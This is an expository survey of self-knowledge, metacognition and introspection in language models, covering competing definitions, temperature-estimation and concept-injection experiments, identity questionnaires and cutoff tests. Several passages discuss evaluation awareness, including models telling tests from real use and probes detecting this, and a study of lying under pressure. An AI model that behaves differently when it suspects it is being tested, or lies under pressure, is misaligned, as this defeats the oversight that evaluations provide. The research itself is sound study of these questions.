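# Kinds of self-knowledge and metacognition in language models

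## Four kinds of self-knowledge and the two parts of metacognition

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Some of that text is about the model itself. A chatbot will tell a user which company built it, how sure it is of an answer, or why it chose one answer over another. Any such statement is a self-report, whether or not it is true and however the model produced it. Researchers who study self-knowledge in language models investigate which self-reports are true and where the true ones come from. Metacognition is psychologists' word for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, and researchers who study it in language models investigate whether a model can assess its own work and then use that assessment.

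Both lines of research use a few technical terms. The *weights* of a model are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that stay fixed once people use the model. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes, layer after layer, while it processes a particular text. They change with every text, and they are what researchers mean by a model's internal state. The *context window* holds the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and what the model has already written in the conversation. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text and then adjust it in *post-training*, which turns it into an assistant with a name, a manner and some rules. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. This reasoning enters the context window,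 so a model that has written "let me check that again" can later read that it hesitated.

### Four statements about one multiplication

Suppose a user asks a model for 47 × 86 and it correctly answers 4042. The user then asks the model about itself and gets four more statements.

"I was made by company X" states a fact about the model. Its truth depends on the company's history, so anyone with the records can check it without running the model.

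"I tend to show my working" attributes a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. One conversation isn't enough to test this claim, so an evaluator has to give the model many sums and count how often it shows its working.

"I get such products right six times in ten" is a claim about capability. It also covers many occasions, but to check it the evaluator needs an answer key as well as a record of the model's behaviour, because the claim is true only if about six in ten of the model's answers are correct.

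The statement "I am wavering between 4042 and 4032" describes a model's internal state during one computation. The printed answer isn't enough to check it, because two models can both print 4042 even if one gives that number nearly all its probability and the other gives 4032 almost as much. Researchers need the activations, or at least the probabilities the model gave each candidate.

These kinds of self-knowledge are not always easy to tell apart. "I am fairly sure of 4042" could be a claim about the model's capability, which an evaluator would check against the share of such answers that are correct, or about the model's state when it answered. How researchers score stated confidence depends partly on which claim they have in mind.

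Experimenters draw similar distinctions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, lists earlier work on whether models can estimate their own knowledge, predict their own behaviour, identify propensities they have learned and recognise their own outputs. Lindsey notes that most of this work did not examine activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) distinguishes the detection of internal states from other self-knowledge, such as when a model trained on examples of insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure. A model can do well at one kind of self-knowledge and poorly at another. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models had a robust grasp of their purpose but did worst on their own functional limits.

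### Four routes to the same sentence

Knowing what a statement is about doesn't tell us how the model arrived at it. The model could have done so in at least four ways, only one of which involves anything like introspection.

The simplest kind of self-knowledge is recall of trained statements. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned those words in training. The model has not inspected its architecture, so it would give the same description even if someone secretly replaced that architecture with another. Recall also includes cases where a model answers a question about itself from the general picture of AI assistants in its training text.

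A model can also infer things about itself from visible text. If the developer's instructions name the company, the model can copy the name. If a user has talked the model into ignoring its rules, the model may notice this because its earlier replies look odd. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, because an outsider with the transcript could notice it too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that models can estimate their own sampling temperature, the setting that governs how random the choice of each next word is, but no more accurately than they can estimate another model's. This suggests that they infer it from the text. Experimenters try to prevent such inferences by hiding the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of model cognition, uses a separate conversational turn to ask the model for a yes-or-no judgement on whether it could answer a question, so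 that its earlier answer and reasoning do not influence the judgement. This works only to the extent that the earlier answer is outside the context window.

A model can also predict its own answer by running the same computation again. If it is asked "what would you answer to 47 × 86?", it can multiply and report the result as a prediction about itself. The multiplication is a first-order process, meaning the computation that does the task itself. The prediction will usually be right, even though nothing in the process represents the model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how easily such a process can seem to represent the model. The experiment trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts so that its replies contained arbitrary words from a list of 50 in first or second position. The model learned to give the right word when asked questions absent from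 the training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The paper's explanation is that an association between a prompt and a word also serves to answer a question about that word. The experiment also restricted the output to the 50 candidates to get a clearer signal, which made the task easier than free prediction.

Lindsey describes a related thought experiment. Someone stimulates a model's activations so that it is inclined to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the inclination supplies the last word. The report is true and the internal state caused it, but until the word came out, nothing in the model represented the fact that it was in that state.

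A second-order process is missing there, meaning a computation that represents something about a first-order process, such as that it is unreliable or that two results are competing. A model reads an internal state when its self-report depends on such a representation. Lindsey looks for indirect signs of one by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. The injected concept is "love", so a "yes" can't simply be that concept leaking into the model's speech. Lindsey grants that this doesn't demonstrate the representation directly. Researchers also disagree about how much introspection requires, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites an argument that a causal link is not enough without privileged access, a way of knowing that outside observers lack.

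A model could arrive at the statement about capability, "I get such products right six times in ten", in different ways, and the statement would be equally true each time. The developer may have published that score and trained the model on the page that reported it. The context window may contain ten earlier products with the user's corrections, so the model only has to count. The model could also work several products twice in its chain of thought and roughly estimate its accuracy from how often the results agree. Or some state that tracks how reliable its arithmetic is could inform the answer.

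Even without introspecting, a model can correctly say that it wavered, though the statement seems to require introspection. Human writing contains many examples of people hesitating between two numbers, and a model can reproduce the phrase when it happens to be true. If its chain of thought contains both 4032 and 4042, the model can also conclude that it wavered by reading that text, as any other reader could.

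A right answer alone is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran twelve models and model variants through nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of caving to pushback and lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. This correlation need not reflect self-knowledge, because the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which can be calculated without asking the model anything, reached 0.53.

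Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much of the variation in evaluation results was specific to each model, and so how much a model could know about itself in particular. On the capability evaluation, only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was model-specific, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model that correctly names its weak subjects has therefore mostly reported what is hard for language models in general. On evaluations of whether agents break policies, the figure was around 97 per cent. Both figures are upper bounds and depend on which models are compared, so their ordering is more reliable than their exact values.

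Predicting its own behaviour better than other models can is stronger evidence of a model's self-knowledge than accuracy alone, but it doesn't show how the model makes the predictions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than different models could, even after those other models had trained on records of it. This is evidence against the explanation that the models were recalling generic statements. They could still have been running the computation again, since a model is the best available simulator of itself and can simulate itself without reading any internal state.

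A wrong answer is also weak evidence, because a flat denial may come from a habit of denying. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants post-trained against refusals did better.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had already studied a question about people that is similar to asking what route a self-report takes. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) wanted to explain how a student preparing for an exam decides what to study and when to stop. They split cognitive processes into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for a name. The meta-level contains a model of the object level, a kind of running simulation of how the work is going. In monitoring, information goes up from the object level, and the meta-level updates its model. In control, information goes down, and the meta-level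 starts, continues or stops an action, or changes the process itself. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking provides no information from the other end, so control needs monitoring as a separate component.

The meta-level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. If the two levels modelled and influenced each other equally, neither would be "meta". Nelson and Narens compare that case to two department chairmen discussing their departments. They also describe a spylike mechanism that has information about the system but no power over it.

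In this loop, the student sets a target for how well each item must be learned, studies an item, judges how well they have learned it, and stops when the judgement reaches the target. The result therefore depends on how accurate the judgement is. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, people were told to study each item until they were certain of recalling it, but they recalled 49 per cent on the test. Control worked as it should, but it relied on monitoring that was badly inaccurate. Monitoring is also not a single ability, since judgements made before learning, judgements about items a person can currently recall, and judgements about items they can't currently recall correlate only weakly with one another.

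When a language model multiplies 47 × 86, the object level is whatever computes the product. Monitoring would be a second-order representation that the tens digit is unsettled, and control would be any change that results from that representation, such as writing out the partial products, calling a calculator, or declining to answer. A language model has no component labeled "meta-level", but the framework doesn't require one. It defines the meta-level as the process that carries information about the other, so both levels could in principle run in the same layers.

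Nelson and Narens also propose treating a person's introspective reports as data to explain, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to find out what it shows faithfully and where it distorts. An early astronomer, by contrast, took the view through the telescope as correct. They allow that even a distorted report can affect what the person does next. Their advice applies to language models' self-reports with little change.

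John Flavell drew another distinction in 1979, between metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive experience. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, restate it in algorithmic form for language models. Metacognitive knowledge is a lasting store with three parts, about the agent, the task and the available strategies. "I am unreliable on two-digit products" belongs to the agent part, "products with several carries are harder" to the task part, and "splitting 86 into 80 and 6 helps" to the strategy part. Only the agent part is about the model itself, so a model with a good grasp of tasks could predict its own failures quite well without knowing anything specific to itself. This fits what Blandfort and Pawar measured.

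Metacognitive experience arises during the task, such as a sense that the material is too hard or that the answer is incoherent. The word "experience" implies a feeling in people, but for a model it need only mean a state that plays the same role. Oh and Gobet mention the spread of a model's probabilities over possible answers as one stand-in, though they offer no experiments. Of the four kinds of self-knowledge, statements about dispositions and capabilities express metacognitive knowledge, while "I am wavering" expresses an experience. In Flavell's account, experiences revise the store of knowledge, and here models fit the theory only loosely. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns about itself from a botched product is lost when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves a note or the developer trains the model again.

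Researchers who study language models use the word "metacognition" far more loosely than either theory allows. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey led from Yale University, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition and note that the term often means only that a model revises its output when prompted to reflect. The definitions they collect differ. Li and colleagues define metacognition as the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations. Lu and colleagues use "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is correct. Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to maintain performance by changing strategy when the task changes, with observable signs of the change as evidence.

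A model that firmly "believes" the product is 4032 would have metacognitive confidence in Lu's sense, even though that answer is wrong. A model that switched to written working when the numbers got longer, and kept its score up by doing so, could satisfy Fleig-Goldstein's definition without making any statement about itself. Neither fact alone would satisfy Li's definition, which depends on where the evaluation comes from. Liu and colleagues accept all of these usages, which is reasonable for a survey but means that two papers reporting "metacognition" may share no finding.

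van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that act through software tools, handle the looseness by asking of each result what exactly the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the outcome controls what the model does next. On their reading the evidence for monitoring is limited and the evidence for control thinner still, with many signals about the quality of an answer going unused.

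## Definitions of introspection and the test each one requires

Researchers use the word "introspection" almost as loosely as "metacognition", but several have defined it explicitly and argued over the same example, a model that works out its own sampling temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the surrounding software picks each next word from the probabilities the model has computed. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable word, and at high temperatures it often picks improbable ones. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, so the model can't have learned the current value in training. Suppose a model writes a sentence, considers it and correctly says "my temperature is high". Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition, and so does the experiment needed to find out.

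### An accurate report with the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) answer yes in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* Under their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. Any causal process counts, including one that runs through text the model has already written.

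Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature because people have no such setting, so a model can't report its own by copying what people write about themselves. In another example, they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They don't count this as introspection, because imitation of human writers explains the report better than any link to what the model computed.

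When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. It did better when they prompted it to write a sentence about elephants, reflect on the sentence, and finish with HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", described this as simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the answer through the sentence, which provides the causal link the definition requires. Comșa and Shanahan offer these outputs as illustrations and did not measure how often the model answers correctly.

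To test whether a report meets this definition, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Accurate reports without this intervention aren't enough, because a report can be based on something that only correlates with the state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this causal bypass. They trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron, one of the units inside the network, at a given word of a text. The text largely determines the activation, so a model can learn to guess it from the text without using the neuron's activation.

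Tang and colleagues scored each model twice, once on natural activations and once after overwriting the activation with another value. They accept a report as faithful only if the model succeeds on both. A model that succeeds only on natural values is bypassing the activation, while one that succeeds only on overwritten values is detecting an anomaly and can't read the activation in normal operation. After ordinary training on correct answers, reports correlated well with natural activations. For neurons in late layers, however, reports on overwritten activations fell to chance unless the word was at the very end of the text. Training on overwritten values as well fixed most of this problem.

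*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* also requires accuracy and grounding, and it describes a test that doesn't involve reading the report. The experimenters trained models to make choices for fictitious characters, such as which washing machine to buy, and then asked the models how much each feature counted. They measured how much each trained part of the network contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 when reports matched choices and 0.08 when they didn't. A shared cause of the choices and reports would explain the difference. However, the experimenters built all the accurate reporters on a version of the model that had trained about three times as long, which could account for part of the gap.

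### An advantage over outsiders

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. His report is accurate and his body temperature caused it, but few people would say he had introspected, since anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

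One proposed definition counts a process as introspection only if it informs an AI about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party has no special knowledge of the situation, and the process need not be infallible. Without the limit on computation, nothing would qualify as introspection, because an outsider could copy the model and examine its internals. The definition has a practical motive. People want introspective models so that they can ask the model instead of relying on an external evaluator, which has no benefit if the evaluator does as well from the same text.

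Testing this requires comparing the model with outsiders who have the same evidence. Song and colleagues did this for temperature in June 2025, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first varied style independently of temperature. Using the elephant prompt, they asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the video game World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, or 567 runs per model. The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the invented creatures than for elephants. The models were judging temperature by how odd the sentence was, but a prompt can make a sentence odd at any temperature.

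For this comparison, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. They compared self-reflection, in which a model judged its own sentence in the same response, with prediction, in which a model received only the prompt and the sentence. The predictor was either a fresh instance of the same model or a different model. Neither self-reflection nor prediction beat chance, and self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by a different model.

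These results count against the temperature example even on the lightweight definition, because a report that is right no more often than a coin toss isn't accurate. They therefore don't show a model passing one definition and failing the other. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* comes closer, finding that models can estimate their own temperature but no better than they estimate another model's. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged self-reflection, because the writer gave its verdict at the temperature being tested, where high settings garble the reasoning, while the predictors all ran at zero.

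Temperature is an unpromising target for introspection because it acts on the output probabilities after the last layer, so it can affect the network only through the words already picked. A model might detect that its own computation gave those words low probability, which a different model would detect less reliably. But a fresh copy of the same model could do this from the same text with the same amount of computation, and Song and colleagues count anyone who can run such a copy as a third party.

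Under Song and colleagues' definition, a model that correctly reports an internal state hasn't introspected if a probe, a small classifier trained on its activations, can read that state with very little computation. Oddly, a model could therefore stop counting as introspective when someone builds a more efficient probe, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the definition won't fit every intuition. It would also count a model that had a very efficient way to read the value of one neuron, and they suggest excluding such low-level states. That would rule out the single-neuron reports that Tang and colleagues trained. Van Duijn and colleagues call the results on whether models have privileged access to anything else mixed, since models have predicted their own behaviour better than others could but have shown no such advantage on grammar.

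### Internal states or future behaviour

Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than the lightweight one, but sets out four criteria that don't involve comparing amounts of computation. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have led to a different report. It must satisfy internality, which means that the state's influence must not pass through text the model has produced. It must also involve metacognitive representation, which means that the model must register that it is in the state, before or while reporting it, instead of merely turning the state into words.

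A temperature inferred from a sentence about elephants fails the internality criterion, even if it is accurate. Meeting that criterion requires a state that can change while the visible text stays the same, and a report that comes before the state has affected the output. Concept injection provides such a state by adding a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations. To make sure the report comes first, Lindsey credits a model with awareness only if, before mentioning the concept, it says it has detected something.

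Lindsey also requires the report to be about internal states. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from the training data alone. They had models predict their own behaviour, so their facts have the form "in situation X, I would do Y". Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling. On Lindsey's reading, a model does predict itself better because it has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection because the model can use them without any explicit awareness of how it is processing the question.

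*Me, Myself, and π* uses the word for both and divides it up. The π stands for the model's policy, written π(a | s), which is the probability that the model produces a as its next word when the text so far is s. Choose some property f of the policy, such as the second word of the reply. A model is "f-introspective" if it can directly and accurately compute f(π(a | s), s). The paper calls this policy introspection and distinguishes three forms:

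- Short-term policy introspection concerns the expected value of some property over the next K words, such as how toxic they will be.
- Long-term policy introspection concerns properties that appear only as K becomes large, such as the decision a model will reach after lengthy reasoning.
- Inverse policy introspection works backwards from an output τ to the hidden input z that makes π(τ | z, s) largest, for instance which of several paraphrased questions led to an answer.

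Mechanistic introspection also involves the model's weights, θ, so the model has to compute f(θ, π(a | s), s). It includes activation introspection, which concerns the representations that are active now, and weight introspection, which concerns how the parameters shape the model's computation in general. Most of what Lindsey calls introspection is activation introspection. The paper does not test either kind of mechanistic introspection.

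*Me, Myself, and π* tests policy introspection by forbidding a chain of thought, so that the model can't write out its answer and read the property off it, and then comparing the model's estimate with other models' estimates of the same quantity. The temperature example fits best under inverse policy introspection, with the temperature setting in place of z, but the Gemini model reasoned about its sentence in writing, which this test doesn't allow. Forbidding a chain of thought stops a model from simulating itself in writing, but the model may still work out its answer within the network and report a property of that answer.

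### A representation of the state itself

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection, partly because of silent simulation. A model has privileged access, in their sense, when its report depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for. A model that silently computes its reply and reports the second word may meet this condition, but it doesn't need to represent its own processing, and neither does the model that predicts its product by multiplying.

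They argue more generally that a language model uses its hidden states for everything it does. When it classifies a film review as angry, it uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on that representation. A report can depend on a state without being about that state, so Singh and colleagues also require the report to come from a second-order process.

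They explain the difference by comparing it to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program can use the values in its memory, for example by adding two numbers, without having any description of them. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of its values and act on those descriptions. For example, it might detect that a variable holds text instead of a number and switch to another routine. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, always uses its hidden states. The question is whether it also represents them, as a reflective program does with its values.

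Accurate reports don't establish that a model monitors its internal state as such. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If interventions enlarge the activations, the rule will report them reliably, through a direct causal path that isn't visible in the text. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the rule would not monitor the state as such. Singh and colleagues compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little unless some larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

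They admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They say the case would be stronger if a state that supposedly represents "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality, and if other processes used it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. They also say experimenters should try to separate the state from its trigger by producing large activations without an intervention and interventions without large activations. Their own experiments follow similar logic, comparing injected concepts with concepts introduced only through the prompt.

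The suggestion that other processes should use the state connects introspection to metacognitive control. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whom Comșa and Shanahan quote, include control in their definition. They say a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. An experiment to test that definition would have to track what the model does after registering the state, as well as what it says.

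The temperature example fails the privileged access condition that Singh and colleagues set, because all the evidence is in the text. It arguably does better on the other condition, since a model that concludes "my word choice is very random" has represented something about its own processing, even if by inference. The sentiment classifier has access to an internal state but doesn't represent it as a state. Showing that a system meets one condition therefore doesn't show that it meets the other.

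Whether access is privileged also depends on which outside observer the model is compared with. Singh and colleagues give the example of models fine-tuned to have hidden preferences, which can report how heavily they weigh each feature of a product. An observer who sees only one conversation couldn't know those weights, but one who can sample many of the model's choices can estimate them. Studies therefore need to specify which observer the model must outperform.

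### The philosophical accounts behind the definitions

Philosophers have had much the same disagreement about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised 2026) divides privileged access into two claims: that knowledge of one's own mental states is especially secure, and that people get it by a method nobody else can use on them. Song and colleagues make the claim about security measurable by comparing reliability for a given amount of computation. Lindsey's internality criterion is closer to the claim about method.

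On inner sense accounts, which go back to John Locke, introspection resembles perception. A mechanism monitors mental states and produces representations of them. The link between the two is causal, so it can fail, and David Armstrong allowed that the mechanism could in principle be connected to somebody else's mind. Singh and colleagues criticise the claim that language models have a dedicated capacity of this kind. Sydney Shoemaker objected that if self-knowledge worked like sight, a rational person could be "self-blind", unable to recognise their own beliefs, which he thought impossible. Amy Kind replied that even if rational creatures always have self-awareness, this doesn't explain how they get it. Shoemaker's argument is of little use for language models, because the experimenters are trying to rule out exactly this kind of case, a network that solves problems well but can't report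 its own states.

Other philosophers hold that people know their own minds largely by inference, much as they know other people's. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that the two kinds of knowledge differ at most in degree, because each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour. Peter Carruthers proposes that people understand themselves using the same "mindreading" system that evolved for dealing with others. In an example by Krista Lawlor, a woman standing by her son's crib finds herself thinking "have another", and has to work out whether she really longs for another child or is only daydreaming. She might do this by imagining a new baby and noticing that the thought makes her happy.

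Some psychological evidence supports the view that people lack direct insight into their reasons. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people said they preferred one product for its quality, though the products were identical and its position had apparently determined their preference. Wilson later accepted that such results concern unconscious causes and don't show that people lack privileged access to conscious ones.

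Transparency accounts start from an observation by Gareth Evans. When you are asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the world, not your own mind. Alex Byrne turns this into a rule of inference that goes from p to "I believe that p". People infer only from premises they believe, so following the rule always yields a true statement about oneself. A model asked whether it thinks 47 × 86 is 4042 can do something similar by multiplying and then answering "yes, I think so". Critics object that considering the question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. The objection also applies to models, because multiplying again shows what the model would answer now, not what it computed a moment ago.

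These accounts give the lightweight definition a philosophical precedent. Comșa and Shanahan side with philosophers who think that people introspect by applying their ordinary understanding of minds to themselves. If those philosophers are right, it would be strange to deny that a model introspects when it does the same thing. Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential view is a view of introspection and that it is easier to satisfy, but they reply that it isn't what motivates claims of emergent introspective awareness in models.

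The woman by the crib infers what she wants from inner speech and feelings that nobody else can observe, whereas the model's evidence is its sentence about elephants, which any user can read. Even Ryle, who compared self-knowledge to eavesdropping, granted that he couldn't overhear another person's silent monologue. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the model's reasoning could take place in a hidden chain of thought, which would hide the evidence from the user, though the developer could still read it. A model that infers its states in this way may know something about itself, but a developer who has the logs learns nothing from its report that another reader couldn't work out from them.

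## Questionnaires on identity and circumstances: knowledge of facts about oneself

The simplest way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask it questions whose answers are on record, such as what its name is, which company made it, what kind of network it is, when its training data ends, and whether it is being tested or talking to a real user. The answer to the last question depends on where the prompt came from.

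Even a model that could read its own activations perfectly would have to learn facts such as its maker's name from text. Some of that text is in the pretraining data, which contains a great deal about earlier models, including conversations people had with them. In post-training, the developer can add examples in which the assistant gives its correct name. The *system prompt*, instructions that the developer's software places before the user's first message, may include the name and the date. The conversation also contains clues about the model's circumstances, such as the lettered options of an exam question.

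According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the software that formats conversations for Meta's Llama models adds a line to the system prompt, just above today's date, giving December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff. Formats for four other model families also include a cutoff line. Users rarely see the system prompt, so they may not realise that a model can answer a question about its cutoff by copying this line. The date below it can also change what the model does. On the benchmarks where changing the date lowered the Llama models' scores by at least ten percentage points, the models refused or questioned the date in 11 to 52 per cent of replies.

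*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o identified itself correctly on OpenAI's website, where the system prompt apparently states the model's identity. Without such a prompt, what was supposedly the same model gave confused answers through the API, especially when asked which version of Claude it was.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024 Laine and colleagues collected many such questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). It has seven task categories and over 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) summarises the tasks as requiring models to report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, work out whether they are being tested or used, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are. Situational awareness here therefore covers both knowing facts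 about oneself and acting on them.

*AI Awareness* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, scored far above both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer on SAD. It is unclear what that score measures. SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that SAD measures situational awareness specifically. Some of the questions also have the same right answer for every model, so a model can answer them without knowing which model it is. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) used four subsets of this kind, including one on facts about language models in general.

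Questions that ask the model whether a piece of text comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use raise a different problem, because any reader of the text has the same evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that Claude 3 Opus once guessed, without being told, that it was in a study of AI self-awareness. A person who received the same odd questions might well have guessed the same.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examines which clues small models use to classify prompts. The models classified 200 prompts from SAD, 100 from a set of school mathematics problems and 100 from a collection of real chats, and explained their reasoning for each. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type of clue, such as the format of the task or a memory of having seen it. These explanations are themselves self-reports, so the clue a model cites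 may not be the one that decided its answer.

Rewording the prompts is a more direct check. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), some models scored below chance on rewritten versions of the SAD items. One set of rewrites lowered the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by about 30 percentage points. Yet a probe trained only on activations from the original prompts still separated test from use almost perfectly in the rewritten ones, scoring at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. The activations therefore still carried the distinction when the models answered incorrectly. But the probe may have detected some other difference between the test and use prompts, so this doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested.

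The questions are part of the problem. Before reusing these SAD items, *AwarenessBench* removed any that were ambiguous, factually wrong or open to dispute. The review of evidence on loss of control says that the results on situational awareness are the most contested it covers, and that the studies mix up calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling.

### Models that name the wrong maker

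Wrong answers are often more informative than right ones because they can show which text they came from. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 models 77 questions about identity, varying the wording and the language. Seven models misidentified themselves, and in 63 per cent of the errors the model named the wrong creator.

Li and colleagues collected some earlier cases of models misidentifying themselves. GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 when users reached it through the programming interface, which would make sense if its training text contained much more about the older model. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when asked in Chinese. The language of a question can change which training text most influences the answer, even though the correct answer is the same in every language.

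Li and colleagues also tested whether the confused models were relabelled copies of other companies' models. They compared the words and parts of speech in the models' output, found clear differences, and concluded that the models were distinct and had hallucinated. I think this is stronger evidence against relabelling than against the possibility that a developer trained its model partly on a competitor's chats. Such training could teach a model to say "I am ChatGPT" without making the rest of its writing match ChatGPT's.

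Newer surveys find the same kind of error. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models misidentified their developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some models naming different companies depending on how the question came up. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI".

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about a model's identity in stories, puzzles and images, and asked up to three follow-up questions when the model gave an evasive answer. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed a wrong identity directly and without hedging in 82 per cent of its conversations and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 per cent, while the rates for GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

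These rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would get a wrong name, because the prompts invited role-play and guessing. A language model also gave all the verdicts, and when Krishna and Jain checked some by hand, they found that it inconsistently separated direct claims from hedged ones. These problems don't explain the differences between versions as easily. Kimi's rate fell from 61 to 11 per cent between versions 2.5 and 2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74 to 14 per cent between 3.5 and 3.6. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened identity training, but haven't confirmed it.

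The history of Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, fits that suspicion. It had once appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer, but when Li and colleagues tested it, it answered every question about its identity with the same sentence naming iFlytek. This stock answer looks much more like a product of post-training than of new insight into its origins.

### Models that give the wrong cutoff

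Unlike the maker's name, the training cutoff leaves traces in a model's weights, which contain information about events before that date but not after it. In principle, a model could estimate its cutoff by checking which events it can recall.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. For each model, they looked for dates after which its answers got sharply worse, and compared these with the training cutoffs stated by the developer and by the model itself. Some models had more than one such date, perhaps because different stages of training used data from different periods.

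| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 November 2023 | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
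| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

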